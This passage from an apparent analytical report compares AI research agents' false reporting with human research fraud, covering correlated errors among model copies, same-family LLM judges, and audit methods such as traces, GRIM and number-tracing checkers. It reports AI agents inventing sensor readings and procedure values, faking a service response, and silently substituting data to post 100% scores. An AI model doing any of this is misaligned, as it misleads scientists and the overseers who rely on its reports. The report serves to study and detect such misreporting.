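The type of check matters as much as how often it happens. In FARS, a separate agent reviews each experiment plan, and software checks whether the outputs are complete. Before finishing the paper, the writing agents compare its numbers with the saved results. That last check can catch an invented number, but not a bad measurement copied accurately. This may be why the unfair comparison in "Cap-and-Spill" survived.

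In some cases measured in 2026, false material passed from one step to the next within a single run. In SciIntegrity-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented readings for the empty sensor file, compared them with an international vibration standard, and then wrote its maintenance schedule. The later steps would have been reasonable if the readings had been real.

Another case is more worrying for chains of agents, because the output was a set of instructions for others to follow. Kimi 2.5 Pro had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a standard procedure for making copper nanoparticles. Some details in the notebook were marked "not fully written here". Kimi filled the gaps with its own values, including a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute, and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step. A person or agent given only the finished procedure would have no reason to suspect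 that these values were not in the notebook. The case shows how an error could spread, but it doesn't measure how often that happens, because Yang and colleagues did not pass the procedure to a second agent.

False findings also spread between human scientists, but usually more slowly. Someone has to read the paper, decide to rely on it and run a new study, which gives them several chances to doubt it. Fujii claimed that the recommended 1 milligram dose of the anti-nausea drug granisetron was ineffective and that 3 milligrams worked remarkably well. Apfel told Retraction Watch that Fujii's results probably hadn't affected patient care in the United States, because people there did not adopt the higher dose. An agent that receives only the previous agent's summary has no clinical experience of its own to check it against.

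A false finding that spreads slowly can still persist, though. The scandal over the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt broke in 2010, but Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that journals are still retracting his papers and that researchers have continued to cite his work. Retracting a paper doesn't automatically change the papers that relied on it.

### When checking can keep pace

Speed can also help the people who check research. If an agent has saved its code and data, another agent can rerun the experiment without waiting months for a laboratory to become free. Repeating an entire FARS project would cost about another $1,120 and could take hours to days, and rerunning only the experiments should cost less. An automated system could do this for every paper, which no scientific field can afford to do for studies run by people.

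Correction could be faster too. If agents record which earlier results each new result depends on, an operator who finds a false one can identify everything based on it, fix the error and rerun the later steps. Human science has no equivalent way to repair the papers that cited Boldt. But the advantage disappears once an agent's papers leave the operator's control, because journals and readers then have to correct them in the usual way.

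Automated checks keep pace best when the answer is clear-cut. Software can look up a reference, compare a number with a log or rerun a program as quickly as agents produce papers. Judging whether a comparison is fair is much harder to automate, and rerunning faulty code will normally give the same faulty result. But if automated checks reliably cleared 70 of the 100 papers in the earlier example, human work would fall from 800 hours to 240, and keeping up with FARS would take about five auditors instead of 15.

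An operator can also withhold papers until they have been checked. Analemma put all the finished papers on its own website, but submitted only a small subset to a preprint server, after a person had checked each one's facts, citations and consistency with its files. Under this kind of rule, a shortage of auditors delays papers instead of letting false ones through. The same rule can apply within a chain of agents, so that a result must pass a check by a person or a reliable automated test before the next agent may use it.

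Checking is least likely to keep pace with new papers when the people producing them don't have to do it. An eight-hour audit would take 16 times as long as generating a paper in 30 minutes, and most of the auditing falls on journals and their reviewers. Barnett and Spick report that some publishers have begun automatically rejecting submissions that use large public datasets. That saves reviewers from reading mass-produced papers but also shuts out honest researchers who use the same data.

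## What follows when many agents are copies of one model?

An operator who can't audit every paper might run each study several times and trust the results that agree. Agreement is good evidence if the runs go wrong for unrelated reasons, as separate laboratories usually do. But runs of the same model can easily produce the same false result.

### Fraud in separate laboratories

A scientist who invents data usually acts alone and in secret. Diederik Stapel's decision to alter his numbers gave psychologists in other countries no reason to invent theirs. If 2 percent of papers contained invented results and each offender acted independently, both papers in a pair reporting the same finding would contain invented results in only one of every 2,500 pairs (0.02 × 0.02).

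This independence is an inference from how fraud usually happens. Surveys such as the Dutch one estimate how many researchers misreport but don't show whether the offenders cluster, and in some situations they clearly do. One supervisor's data can end up in many people's work. Stapel supervised ten tainted theses, which a reader could have mistaken for ten separate pieces of evidence.

Published results across a whole field can also err in the same direction. This will happen if most laboratories leave out their failed studies, even if the scientists never meet. Shared expectations can likewise push fraudulent results in one direction. Stapel moved his numbers towards the result that the literature had led him to expect, and another fraudster who had read the same papers would probably have done so too.

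Paper mills are the closest human counterpart to copies of a model, because one business produces papers that appear under many names. Duplicated images link many of the articles that Richardson and colleagues studied, which would be unlikely if the authors had worked separately.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Given the same task and files, two copies assign essentially the same probability to every possible next word. They can still write different things, because most systems choose partly at random among the likely words, and a small early difference can lead to larger ones later. But both copies have the same knowledge and habits.

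Some of the similarity seems to come from post-training. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after a stage that trains them on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. They measured error correlation, which is 0 if two copies' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the copies are always wrong on the same questions. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version nearly nine times larger. Accuracy changed much less. Preference training may make copies more alike and also encourage them to hand in complete reports, although these models answered quiz questions rather than writing papers.

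More randomness makes copies less alike, but too much also makes them less accurate. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71 to 69 percent. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21 and accuracy to 62 percent, so some of the variety came from extra mistakes.

Operators often run all their copies in the same harness too. The harness in SciIntegrity-Bench cut the middle out of long outputs, so every copy running in it would have missed any warning there.

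The papers from *Into the Unknown* contain signs of shared faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that which agent wrote a paper, which problem it addressed and how long the run took together accounted for 77 percent of the variation in integrity scores. With nine agents and 15 problems, some of that fit would arise by chance, but most of it wouldn't. After allowing for the agent and the problem, they found that longer runs scored no worse, which is some evidence against the idea that agents misreport mainly because they lose track of long projects. The harness can't explain all the differences between agents, because four Claude models ran in the same harness and their pass rates on the integrity questions ranged from 60 to 90 percent.

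### The effective number of reports

The effective number of reports is how many independent reports would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose that N reports answer the same question, that each is equally likely to be wrong, and that every pair has error correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of one report's error, the variance of the average error is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

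For independent reports the variance is σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In tests of four small models, Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent reports, and a hundred copies count as 1.46. Adding copies can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ (here 1.47), where ρ is the correlation. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, derives the same ceiling.

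The effect on a pair of reports is easier to picture. Suppose each copy is wrong 20 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, learning that one copy was wrong would leave the other's chance of error at 0.20. With a correlation of 0.68, it rises to

0.20 + 0.68 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74.

Both copies are then wrong about 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if their errors were independent.

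Now suppose that 100 copies report on the same question. On average 20 of them are wrong, whatever the correlation. With independent errors, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the number wrong will usually be between 12 and 28. With a correlation of 0.68, the standard deviation is

4 × √(1 + 99 × 0.68) ≈ 33.

A standard deviation larger than the average means the number of wrong copies is often close to zero and occasionally very large. In one simple model with this correlation, all the copies succeed or fail together on 68 percent of questions and err independently on the rest. All 100 copies are then wrong on about 14 percent of questions, none are wrong on about 54 percent, and roughly 20 are wrong on the remaining 32 percent.

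A majority vote doesn't help much when the agents are copies of one model. Nine independent reports, each with a 20 percent chance of error, would produce a wrong majority about 2 percent of the time. In the simple model, nine copies produce one about 14 percent of the time, which is not much better than asking a single copy.

These calculations apply to copies working on the same question. If 100 copies write about 100 different questions, their errors may be much closer to independent, unless something such as a faulty harness affects them all.

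### What researchers have measured

The figure of 0.68 comes from an unusual setting, a study by Begin and colleagues of prediction markets, in which participants bet on answers and the price combines their opinions. The agents chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The correlation between runs of the same model ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. A market of ten Llama agents was 67.6 percent accurate, no better than the 70.2 percent of a single agent working alone. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 agents did about the same.

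All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and far weaker than the models that now write papers. Begin and colleagues also acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may inflate the correlation, because models trained on similar text will have learned the same ones.

Using different models helps only somewhat. The correlation between different models in the same tests was 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined many more models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent,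 compared with 13 percent for guessing.

Those percentages can't replace ρ in the formula, because they measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They still matter for research agents, because two false reports are more convincing if they contain the same false result.

More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy predicted agreement better than having the same developer did. Switching to a better model may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this result, because two good models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error.

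In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found even higher error correlations between models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

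| Reporters | Error correlation | Effective number of ten reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Models from three companies (Spiro) | 0.77 on average | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters (range cited by Spiro) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 |

The table doesn't show that models from different companies are more alike than copies of one model. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. If two forecasters answer "50 percent" to everything, their errors have a correlation of 1, because the shared outcome determines both. Much of the 0.77 could therefore come from caution on hard questions. The human range comes from earlier research, so it may not be directly comparable either. Even so, human forecasters don't seem to be fully independent,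 and at a correlation of 0.3, ten of them would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

None of these three studies measured false research reports. *Into the Unknown* can't show how often copies of one agent misreport in the same way, because Lee and colleagues collected only one paper from each agent on each problem. The closest evidence comes from SciIntegrity-Bench, where three tasks were run repeatedly. Under completion pressure, one run of any model on a task was enough to predict whether the model would invent data in its other runs of that task.

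Copies were less consistent in admitting that they had made up data than in making it up, so misreporting must be less correlated across copies than making up data is. Three tasks are too few to estimate either correlation properly.

A direct measurement would need several papers by the same agent on each problem, and an audit of every paper for false statements. The 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours of running time. On that scale, ten papers for each pairing of agent and problem would take about 19,400 hours, though many of them could run in parallel. Shorter tasks would be a sensible place to start.

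### When copies reach different conclusions

Copies of a model can also disagree a great deal. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and a precisely defined quantity to estimate, and let them choose the methods. They used three datasets, four models and five versions of the instructions. One version was neutral, one called the hypothesis plausible, one called it implausible, and two told the analyst to look for support for it. The stronger of those two openly encouraged something like p-hacking. Another AI system checked the methods used in the 4,946 runs, and 3,303 (67 percent) passed.

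One task used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The runs that passed the check produced both negative and positive estimates. Across the three datasets, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones. Changing the model also shifted the results.

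Human analysts disagree in a similar way. Bertran and colleagues reused a dataset that 29 teams of researchers had already analyzed to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty of those teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

The difference in tasks can explain why these results seem to contradict the high correlations. A TruthfulQA question has one right answer and a tempting wrong one, so copies tend to make the same mistake. The survey data allow many defensible analyses, and small random differences between runs can lead to different choices of control variables or statistical model. Bertran and colleagues also set the randomness fairly high to encourage variety. When they gave the agents the documented method of one human team that had analyzed the football data, the estimates clustered around that team's result, so copies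 probably vary most when the operator leaves the most choices to them.

Variety between prompts also does not make copies with the same prompt independent. If an operator tells 100 copies to look for supporting evidence, the instruction biases all 100 in the same direction. In the prediction-market experiments, giving each agent a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. An operator would have to vary the instructions deliberately to get this benefit, and, as Bertran and colleagues point out, the copies could still share blind spots from their training data.

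Variety also makes selective reporting easier, because it gives a dishonest or careless operator more defensible results to choose from.

The same runs could help measure how closely misreporting is correlated among copies, since they include many attempts by each model at the same task. The AI auditor rejected some runs for invented outputs and others for estimating the wrong quantity or leaving out the uncertainty. Separating the invented outputs and comparing them task by task would show whether copies tend to invent results in the same places.

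### One fault, one fix

Correlated errors make each audit more informative about the other reports. Suppose an auditor checks one of the 100 reports on the same question, each of which has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If errors were independent, the result wouldn't change that chance for any other report. With a correlation of 0.68, finding an error raises it to 74 percent, and finding none lowers it to about 6 percent. One careful audit can therefore give the operator a fairly good idea of whether to trust the rest.

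A fault found in one copy also gives everyone who uses the same model a reason to check for it. When an inquiry exposed Yoshitaka Fujii, journals knew to check his other papers, but they didn't learn which other anaesthetists had invented data. Knowing about Claude Fable 5's faulty completion checker is more useful, because any laboratory that uses the model can look for the same flaw in its own agents' checkers.

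Alfaqeeh and colleagues found several patterns of misattributed numbers that are suited to this kind of search. Agents reported a standard deviation as an average, credited the new method with a result from the baseline, or presented the result of one run as the average of several. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computation, but the matching number in the files was a step's running time in seconds.

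Fixes can spread in the same way. A university that wants more honest reporting has to persuade its researchers one by one, and new ones arrive every year. A developer can retrain a model once and update it for every customer who uses it through the company's servers. An operator can also change the instructions that all its agents receive, for example by removing a ban on stopping.

A fix doesn't automatically reach every copy, though. Anyone who has downloaded an openly released model, such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, keeps the old weights until they choose to replace them. Scientists may also keep using an old version so that their new experiments remain comparable with earlier ones. Updating the model also doesn't correct papers that the faulty version has already written. If an update introduces a new fault, that fault spreads as quickly as a fix.

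Disagreement between laboratories is one way human errors come to light, but copies of a model that all make the same mistake don't disagree. Repeating a study is therefore a weaker test when the same model does both studies.

### When the judge belongs to the same family

An LLM judge can miss errors in the work it audits because it would make the same ones. Kim and colleagues tested this by using each model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same answer. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

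The earlier figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports on yes-or-no questions and 20 of them are wrong. The judge works out each answer for itself, is also wrong 20 percent of the time, and flags any report that disagrees with it.

| Judge | Error correlation with the agent | False reports caught | False reports passed | Correct reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
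| Unrelated to the agent | 0 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| A different model | 0.40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A copy of the agent | 0.68 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The copy misses three-quarters of the false reports. It also flags the fewest reports overall, so an operator who estimated the agent's error rate from the number of flags would put it at about 10 percent instead of the true 20 percent. An unrelated judge would flag 32 reports, making the agent look worse than it is.

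A judge that can open the agent's files should do better than this, because comparing a number with a log is easier than working out the right result. A copy might also recognise a mistake when reading, even if it would have made the same one when writing. How much this helps probably depends on the fault. A missing file is hard to overlook, but a judge that considers an unfair comparison normal may accept it.

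The 84 percent failure rate in *Into the Unknown* depends on grading by GPT-6 Astra, which also came first among the agents it graded. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same rubric. Opus passed 12 of them on integrity, while Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Opus passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed.

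Both judges nevertheless rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest by a wide margin. The Anthropic judge was not related to OpenAI's agents and had no such reason to favour them over Anthropic's own, so its rating is evidence against the suspicion that Astra ranked OpenAI first only because it was grading related models. The ratings are weaker evidence of the exact size of the lead, since the sample had only three or four papers from each agent. The judges also ran in different harnesses with different access to files, which may explain some of the gap between 6 and 12. Both judges may have missed some faults, since models from different companies can share blind spots.

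Astra's repeated gradings can't reveal those faults. The four gradings agreed on 90 percent of the individual questions, but they all came from copies of one model, and copies tend to repeat the model's consistent mistakes.

In *Many AI Analysts*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited runs by four models, including its own. Among runs with neutral instructions, it rejected only 5 percent of Sonnet's, compared with 19 to 29 percent for the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have approved of methods it would have chosen itself. The auditor rejected 48 percent of Sonnet's runs when the instructions encouraged p-hacking, so it was not always lenient towards its own model. Human reviewers would need to check a sample of the accepted runs to settle the question.

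Different judges on a panel also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise reports sharply diminishing returns from enlarging a panel of 32.

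Choosing judges from different model families reduces shared errors in some tests. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data and found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The benefit was less clear in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where family alone did not explain which judges shared errors, though it mattered on one dataset. Its ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

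A judge from a different company is therefore not guaranteed to be independent. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to calibrate the error rate for each pairing of model and judge. For a research agent, that would mean giving candidate judges a set of the agent's reports that people have already audited, and choosing the judge that misses the fewest false statements.

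## How is false reporting found out in each case?

Human research fraud is usually discovered because someone close to the work notices and reports it. An AI agent has no such colleagues, but it often leaves a record of nearly everything it did, and an auditor can rerun the agent under different conditions.

### Colleagues who report fraud

*Addressing researcher fraud* reports that the most common source of allegations is whistleblowing by someone close to the research. Part of the evidence comes from studies of past cases, such as *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012), which used a convenience sample (cases chosen because they were easy to find). Such a sample includes only detected fraud, so it can't show how much fraud colleagues miss or don't report.

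People who witness research misconduct may not report much of it. Even whistleblowers who turn out to be right often lose income, working relationships and their future in science. In a survey described in *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, fewer than one in three US National Science Foundation fellows said they would report misconduct, and more than half weren't sure they would do anything.

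Fraud can also come out without an insider reporting it. Discover contrasts Diederik Stapel, whom internal whistleblowers exposed, with Dirk Smeesters, a psychologist at Erasmus University who resigned in June 2012. A university committee found the results in two of Smeesters's papers statistically highly unlikely. He couldn't produce the raw data, and he told the committee he had cherry-picked data to reach significance.

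### Clues in published numbers and images

Some false numbers are arithmetically impossible, and a reader can detect them without seeing any data. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, explain how to do this for averages of whole numbers, such as ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In their invented example, 28 people rate how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. But a mean of 5.19 needs a total of 28 × 5.19 = 145.32, and the nearest possible totals give

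145 / 28 = 5.18 and 146 / 28 = 5.21.

No set of 28 ratings has a mean of 5.19, so either the mean or the number of people is wrong.

The test works best on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a randomly mistyped mean has a 72 percent chance of being impossible. With 75 people, the chance is 25 percent, and with 100 or more, every ending can occur.

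Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received it for nine, and confirmed a reporting error in all nine. An impossible mean may be only a typing mistake, but Brown and Heathers describe a pattern that looks worse, in which the paper's test statistic exactly matches what an online calculator gives for that mean. Genuine statistics come from unrounded data, so they usually differ slightly from the calculator's answer.

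Another program, statcheck, looks for inconsistent p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Statcheck recalculates it from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number related to sample size) and compares the answer with the published value. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran it on eight journals in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. Half of the 16,695 articles with results it could read had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that may have changed whether a result was significant. These more serious errors were more common among results reported as significant, which could indicate bias. Statcheck usually can't read tables or unusual formats, and in a check of 49 articles it found only 67.5 percent of the results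 that people had found by hand.

Images can expose fraud when the same picture appears as evidence for different experiments. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a planned review of treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. The researchers became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, while no treatment worked well in patients. They checked the images by eye and with Imagetwin, a program that compares pictures with about 75 million published images, and found problems in 243 of 608 articles (40 percent). By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of these and retracted 19.

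Before they had software to detect duplicated images, journals depended heavily on tip-offs. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* explains that, until recently, the publisher could not reliably find such images unless a reviewer, editor or outside investigator pointed them out.

### Which methods depend on people

Whistleblowing on a human researcher depends on a colleague who knows what happened and is willing to take a risk by reporting it. An operator can ask a second AI agent to report the first one's faults. The second agent has no career to lose, but it may overlook the same problems as the first.

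The GRIM test and statcheck work partly because people type in numbers by hand. A scientist who makes up a mean may forget that it has to fit the sample size. An agent that invents a whole data file and then runs ordinary statistical software on it will report consistent means and p-values. These tests can catch numbers that an agent makes up while writing, but they miss well-analysed false data, whether an agent or a person invented it.

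Checks for reused images work best when reusing a picture is easier than producing a convincing new one. A dishonest scientist can reuse a photograph of tissue more easily than prepare another sample. But an agent can draw a new graph from invented data in seconds, so it has little reason to reuse an old one.

### What an agent leaves behind

Smeesters could not produce his raw data, but many agents save theirs automatically. For each paper in *Into the Unknown*, the published files include the paper's source text, code, settings, logs and results, and sometimes the agent's full sequence of actions. The judge used these files to find discrepancies that no one could have noticed from the paper alone. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repeats of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

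An auditor can also restart the same agent with one condition changed, which nobody can do with a scientist. If the agent's report differs consistently over repeated runs, the changed condition is probably the cause. SciIntegrity-Bench ran this kind of test by removing the ban on stopping.

Giving agents impossible tasks, as SciIntegrity-Bench did, makes auditing easier because the auditor doesn't need to know the right answer. If the data file is empty, for example, any measurement reported from it is false. The method is less useful if an agent recognises the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary work.

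### Rerunning two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that write complete papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task so that the underlying models would not have seen it in training. The systems had to develop a method for learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, such as one requiring exactly three triangles. Luo and colleagues then tested separately for four faults.

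The first check was whether the systems chose easy datasets. Each system could pick four from a list of 20, all with random names and an earlier best score. Agent Laboratory did not select by difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 favoured datasets with high earlier scores, and 47 percent of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent when the list omitted the scores.

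Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the test labels to find out whether the systems used test answers during training. Even a perfect method should then have scored only about 80 or 70 percent, so a much higher score would suggest cheating. In 20 runs of each system, they found no use of the test answers.

Some scores were too high because of a different fault, which the experiment wasn't designed to detect and which is closer to misreporting. The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, then reported scores of 100 percent in three runs and 97 percent in another. Some of its papers didn't mention the change. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither.

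The third experiment offered two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and added errors that lowered one more than the other. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it gave the lower score. With the order reversed, it usually reported both, but in three of the ten runs where the second measure gave the higher score, it reported only the second. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both but sometimes substituted measures of its own. Luo and colleagues found arbitrary choices but no evidence of deliberate misuse, and three runs are too few to establish it.

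The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which results to pursue or report. Both use an automated scoring step to compare experiments. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and then reversed only their test scores. The reversal would not have changed a sound choice, because selecting the best test score inflates the reported result, much as p-hacking does.

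| Candidate, ranked by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. Only the test scores differed, so they must have caused the shift. Newer models are better than the ones in these systems, but they might not remove this fault if the scoring step still has access to the test results.

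### How much logs and code help an auditor

Luo and colleagues also measured how much easier these faults are to detect with a trace. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of which contained it, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the faulty ones. The model classified each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faulty projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
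|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Use of test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than about chance when it had only the paper. Giving it the logs and code helped a lot, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects contain a fault. At its overall detection and false-alarm rates, the auditor would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound projects, so fewer than one in four of its flags would be correct.

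The audit may also have been easier than a real one. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand and changed the logs to match. A careful auditor could find these faults in the logs, but an agent that concealed a fault would leave a less helpful record.

### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked the *Into the Unknown* papers for a narrower kind of fault, misattributed numbers. Of the 256 numbers they labelled by hand, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 were misattributed, and 6 weren't in the available files.

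Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were misattributed, after adjusting for how they chose the sample. They couldn't show that any of the six missing numbers was fabricated, and some came from earlier literature.

Both labellers were on the research team, but they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that they each labelled independently. The labels record where a number came from, not whether the mistake made the agent's results look better, so they can't separate carelessness from bias.

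A simple automated check searches the agent's files for each reported number. In these papers, 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers passed this check, because the files contain so many values that almost any short decimal appears somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues created false numbers by adding seven to the last digit of real ones, 88 percent of those also matched a value in the files.

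They therefore built a checker that also compares words. It takes the words around a number in the paper, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every result in the files that rounds to the same number and compares those words with the result's name and location. If C is the set of words from the paper and E is the set from the file, the score is

shared words / (√(all distinct words in C and E) × √(words in C)).

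Suppose C has eight words, E has six, and they share three. Together they contain 11 distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√11 × √8), or about 0.32. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all ten. This second test guards against chance matches in files full of similar results.

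The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and people had traced 78 of those (92 percent) to the right source. The sample included extra certified numbers by design, and the checker would certify only about 23 percent of results in the papers as a whole. People could trace most of the uncertified results, so a missing certificate isn't evidence that a number is false.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 95 percent of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Requiring both methods to accept a number was more reliable. Of the numbers not used to tune the checker, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

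Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 papers. On average, it certified 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, though there were only four of them, and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's. For each of the other seven agents, the average was between 8 and 17 percent.

Opus 5.5 had an oddly low 14 percent, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge asked only two or three questions per paper about where numbers came from, all concerning the main results. Opus may have reported its main results correctly but documented the rest poorly, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues say they would need more labelled numbers from Opus to confirm this.

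As a judge, Opus passed twice as many of the 30 regraded papers as Astra. It was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies could be due to chance. Nobody settled the disputed questions by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

### Where traces fall short

A complete trace can be too long for anyone to read. Kimi K3 took a median of 4,409 steps per paper, which would take about 12 hours to read at ten seconds per step. The checking software also failed to finish 33 of the 135 papers, nearly all because the files were too large or the search took too long.

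A trace can also contain false evidence. The checker treats an agent's result files as genuine, so it could certify a number that the agent had invented and saved under a suitable name. In SciIntegrity-Bench, Qwen3.5 faked a service response, which shows that agents sometimes create false supporting records. Rerunning the code would expose a result that no program in the files can produce, but it wouldn't expose a program written to generate false data.

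A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the commands it runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its answer. A log kept by the harness can establish that an agent ran nine experiments instead of ten, but the agent's explanation that it stopped to save time may have nothing to do with why it stopped.

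For many systems, outsiders have no trace to examine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found released AI scientist systems seldom provide the traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result. Three of the seven systems that Luo and colleagues list are not open source, including Zochi, which produced a paper that a major language-processing conference accepted in 2025. If a system's developers publish only the finished paper, a reader is in the same position as the auditor that did no better than chance.

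### What is easier and harder to catch in agents

False claims of completed work are probably the easiest misreports to catch in an agent that has left a full trace, because software can count the runs in the log and compare the total with the number reported in the paper. To learn that a scientist ran nine experiments instead of ten, an investigator would usually need the laboratory's notes or a colleague who was there. Misattributed numbers are also easier to catch in agents than in scientists, because an auditor can search every result file instead of asking the author for a spreadsheet.

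An unfair comparison is hard to catch in either case, even with a full trace.

Invented data can be harder to catch in an agent than in a scientist. A scientist who claims to have tested 200 patients needs a clinic, staff and consent forms, and any of these can reveal the fraud. An agent working only on a computer can produce a data file, an analysis and a log that all agree. An auditor then has to check where the data came from, for example by asking the owner of a sensor for the original readings.

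Selective reporting is easier to catch within a single run than across several, because the run's trace can include analyses that the paper leaves out. But the auditor tested by Luo and colleagues still missed a third of the projects in which results had been selected by their test scores. When selecting across runs, an operator can start 20, publish the most favourable one and provide its complete trace, which will contain no record of the other 19.

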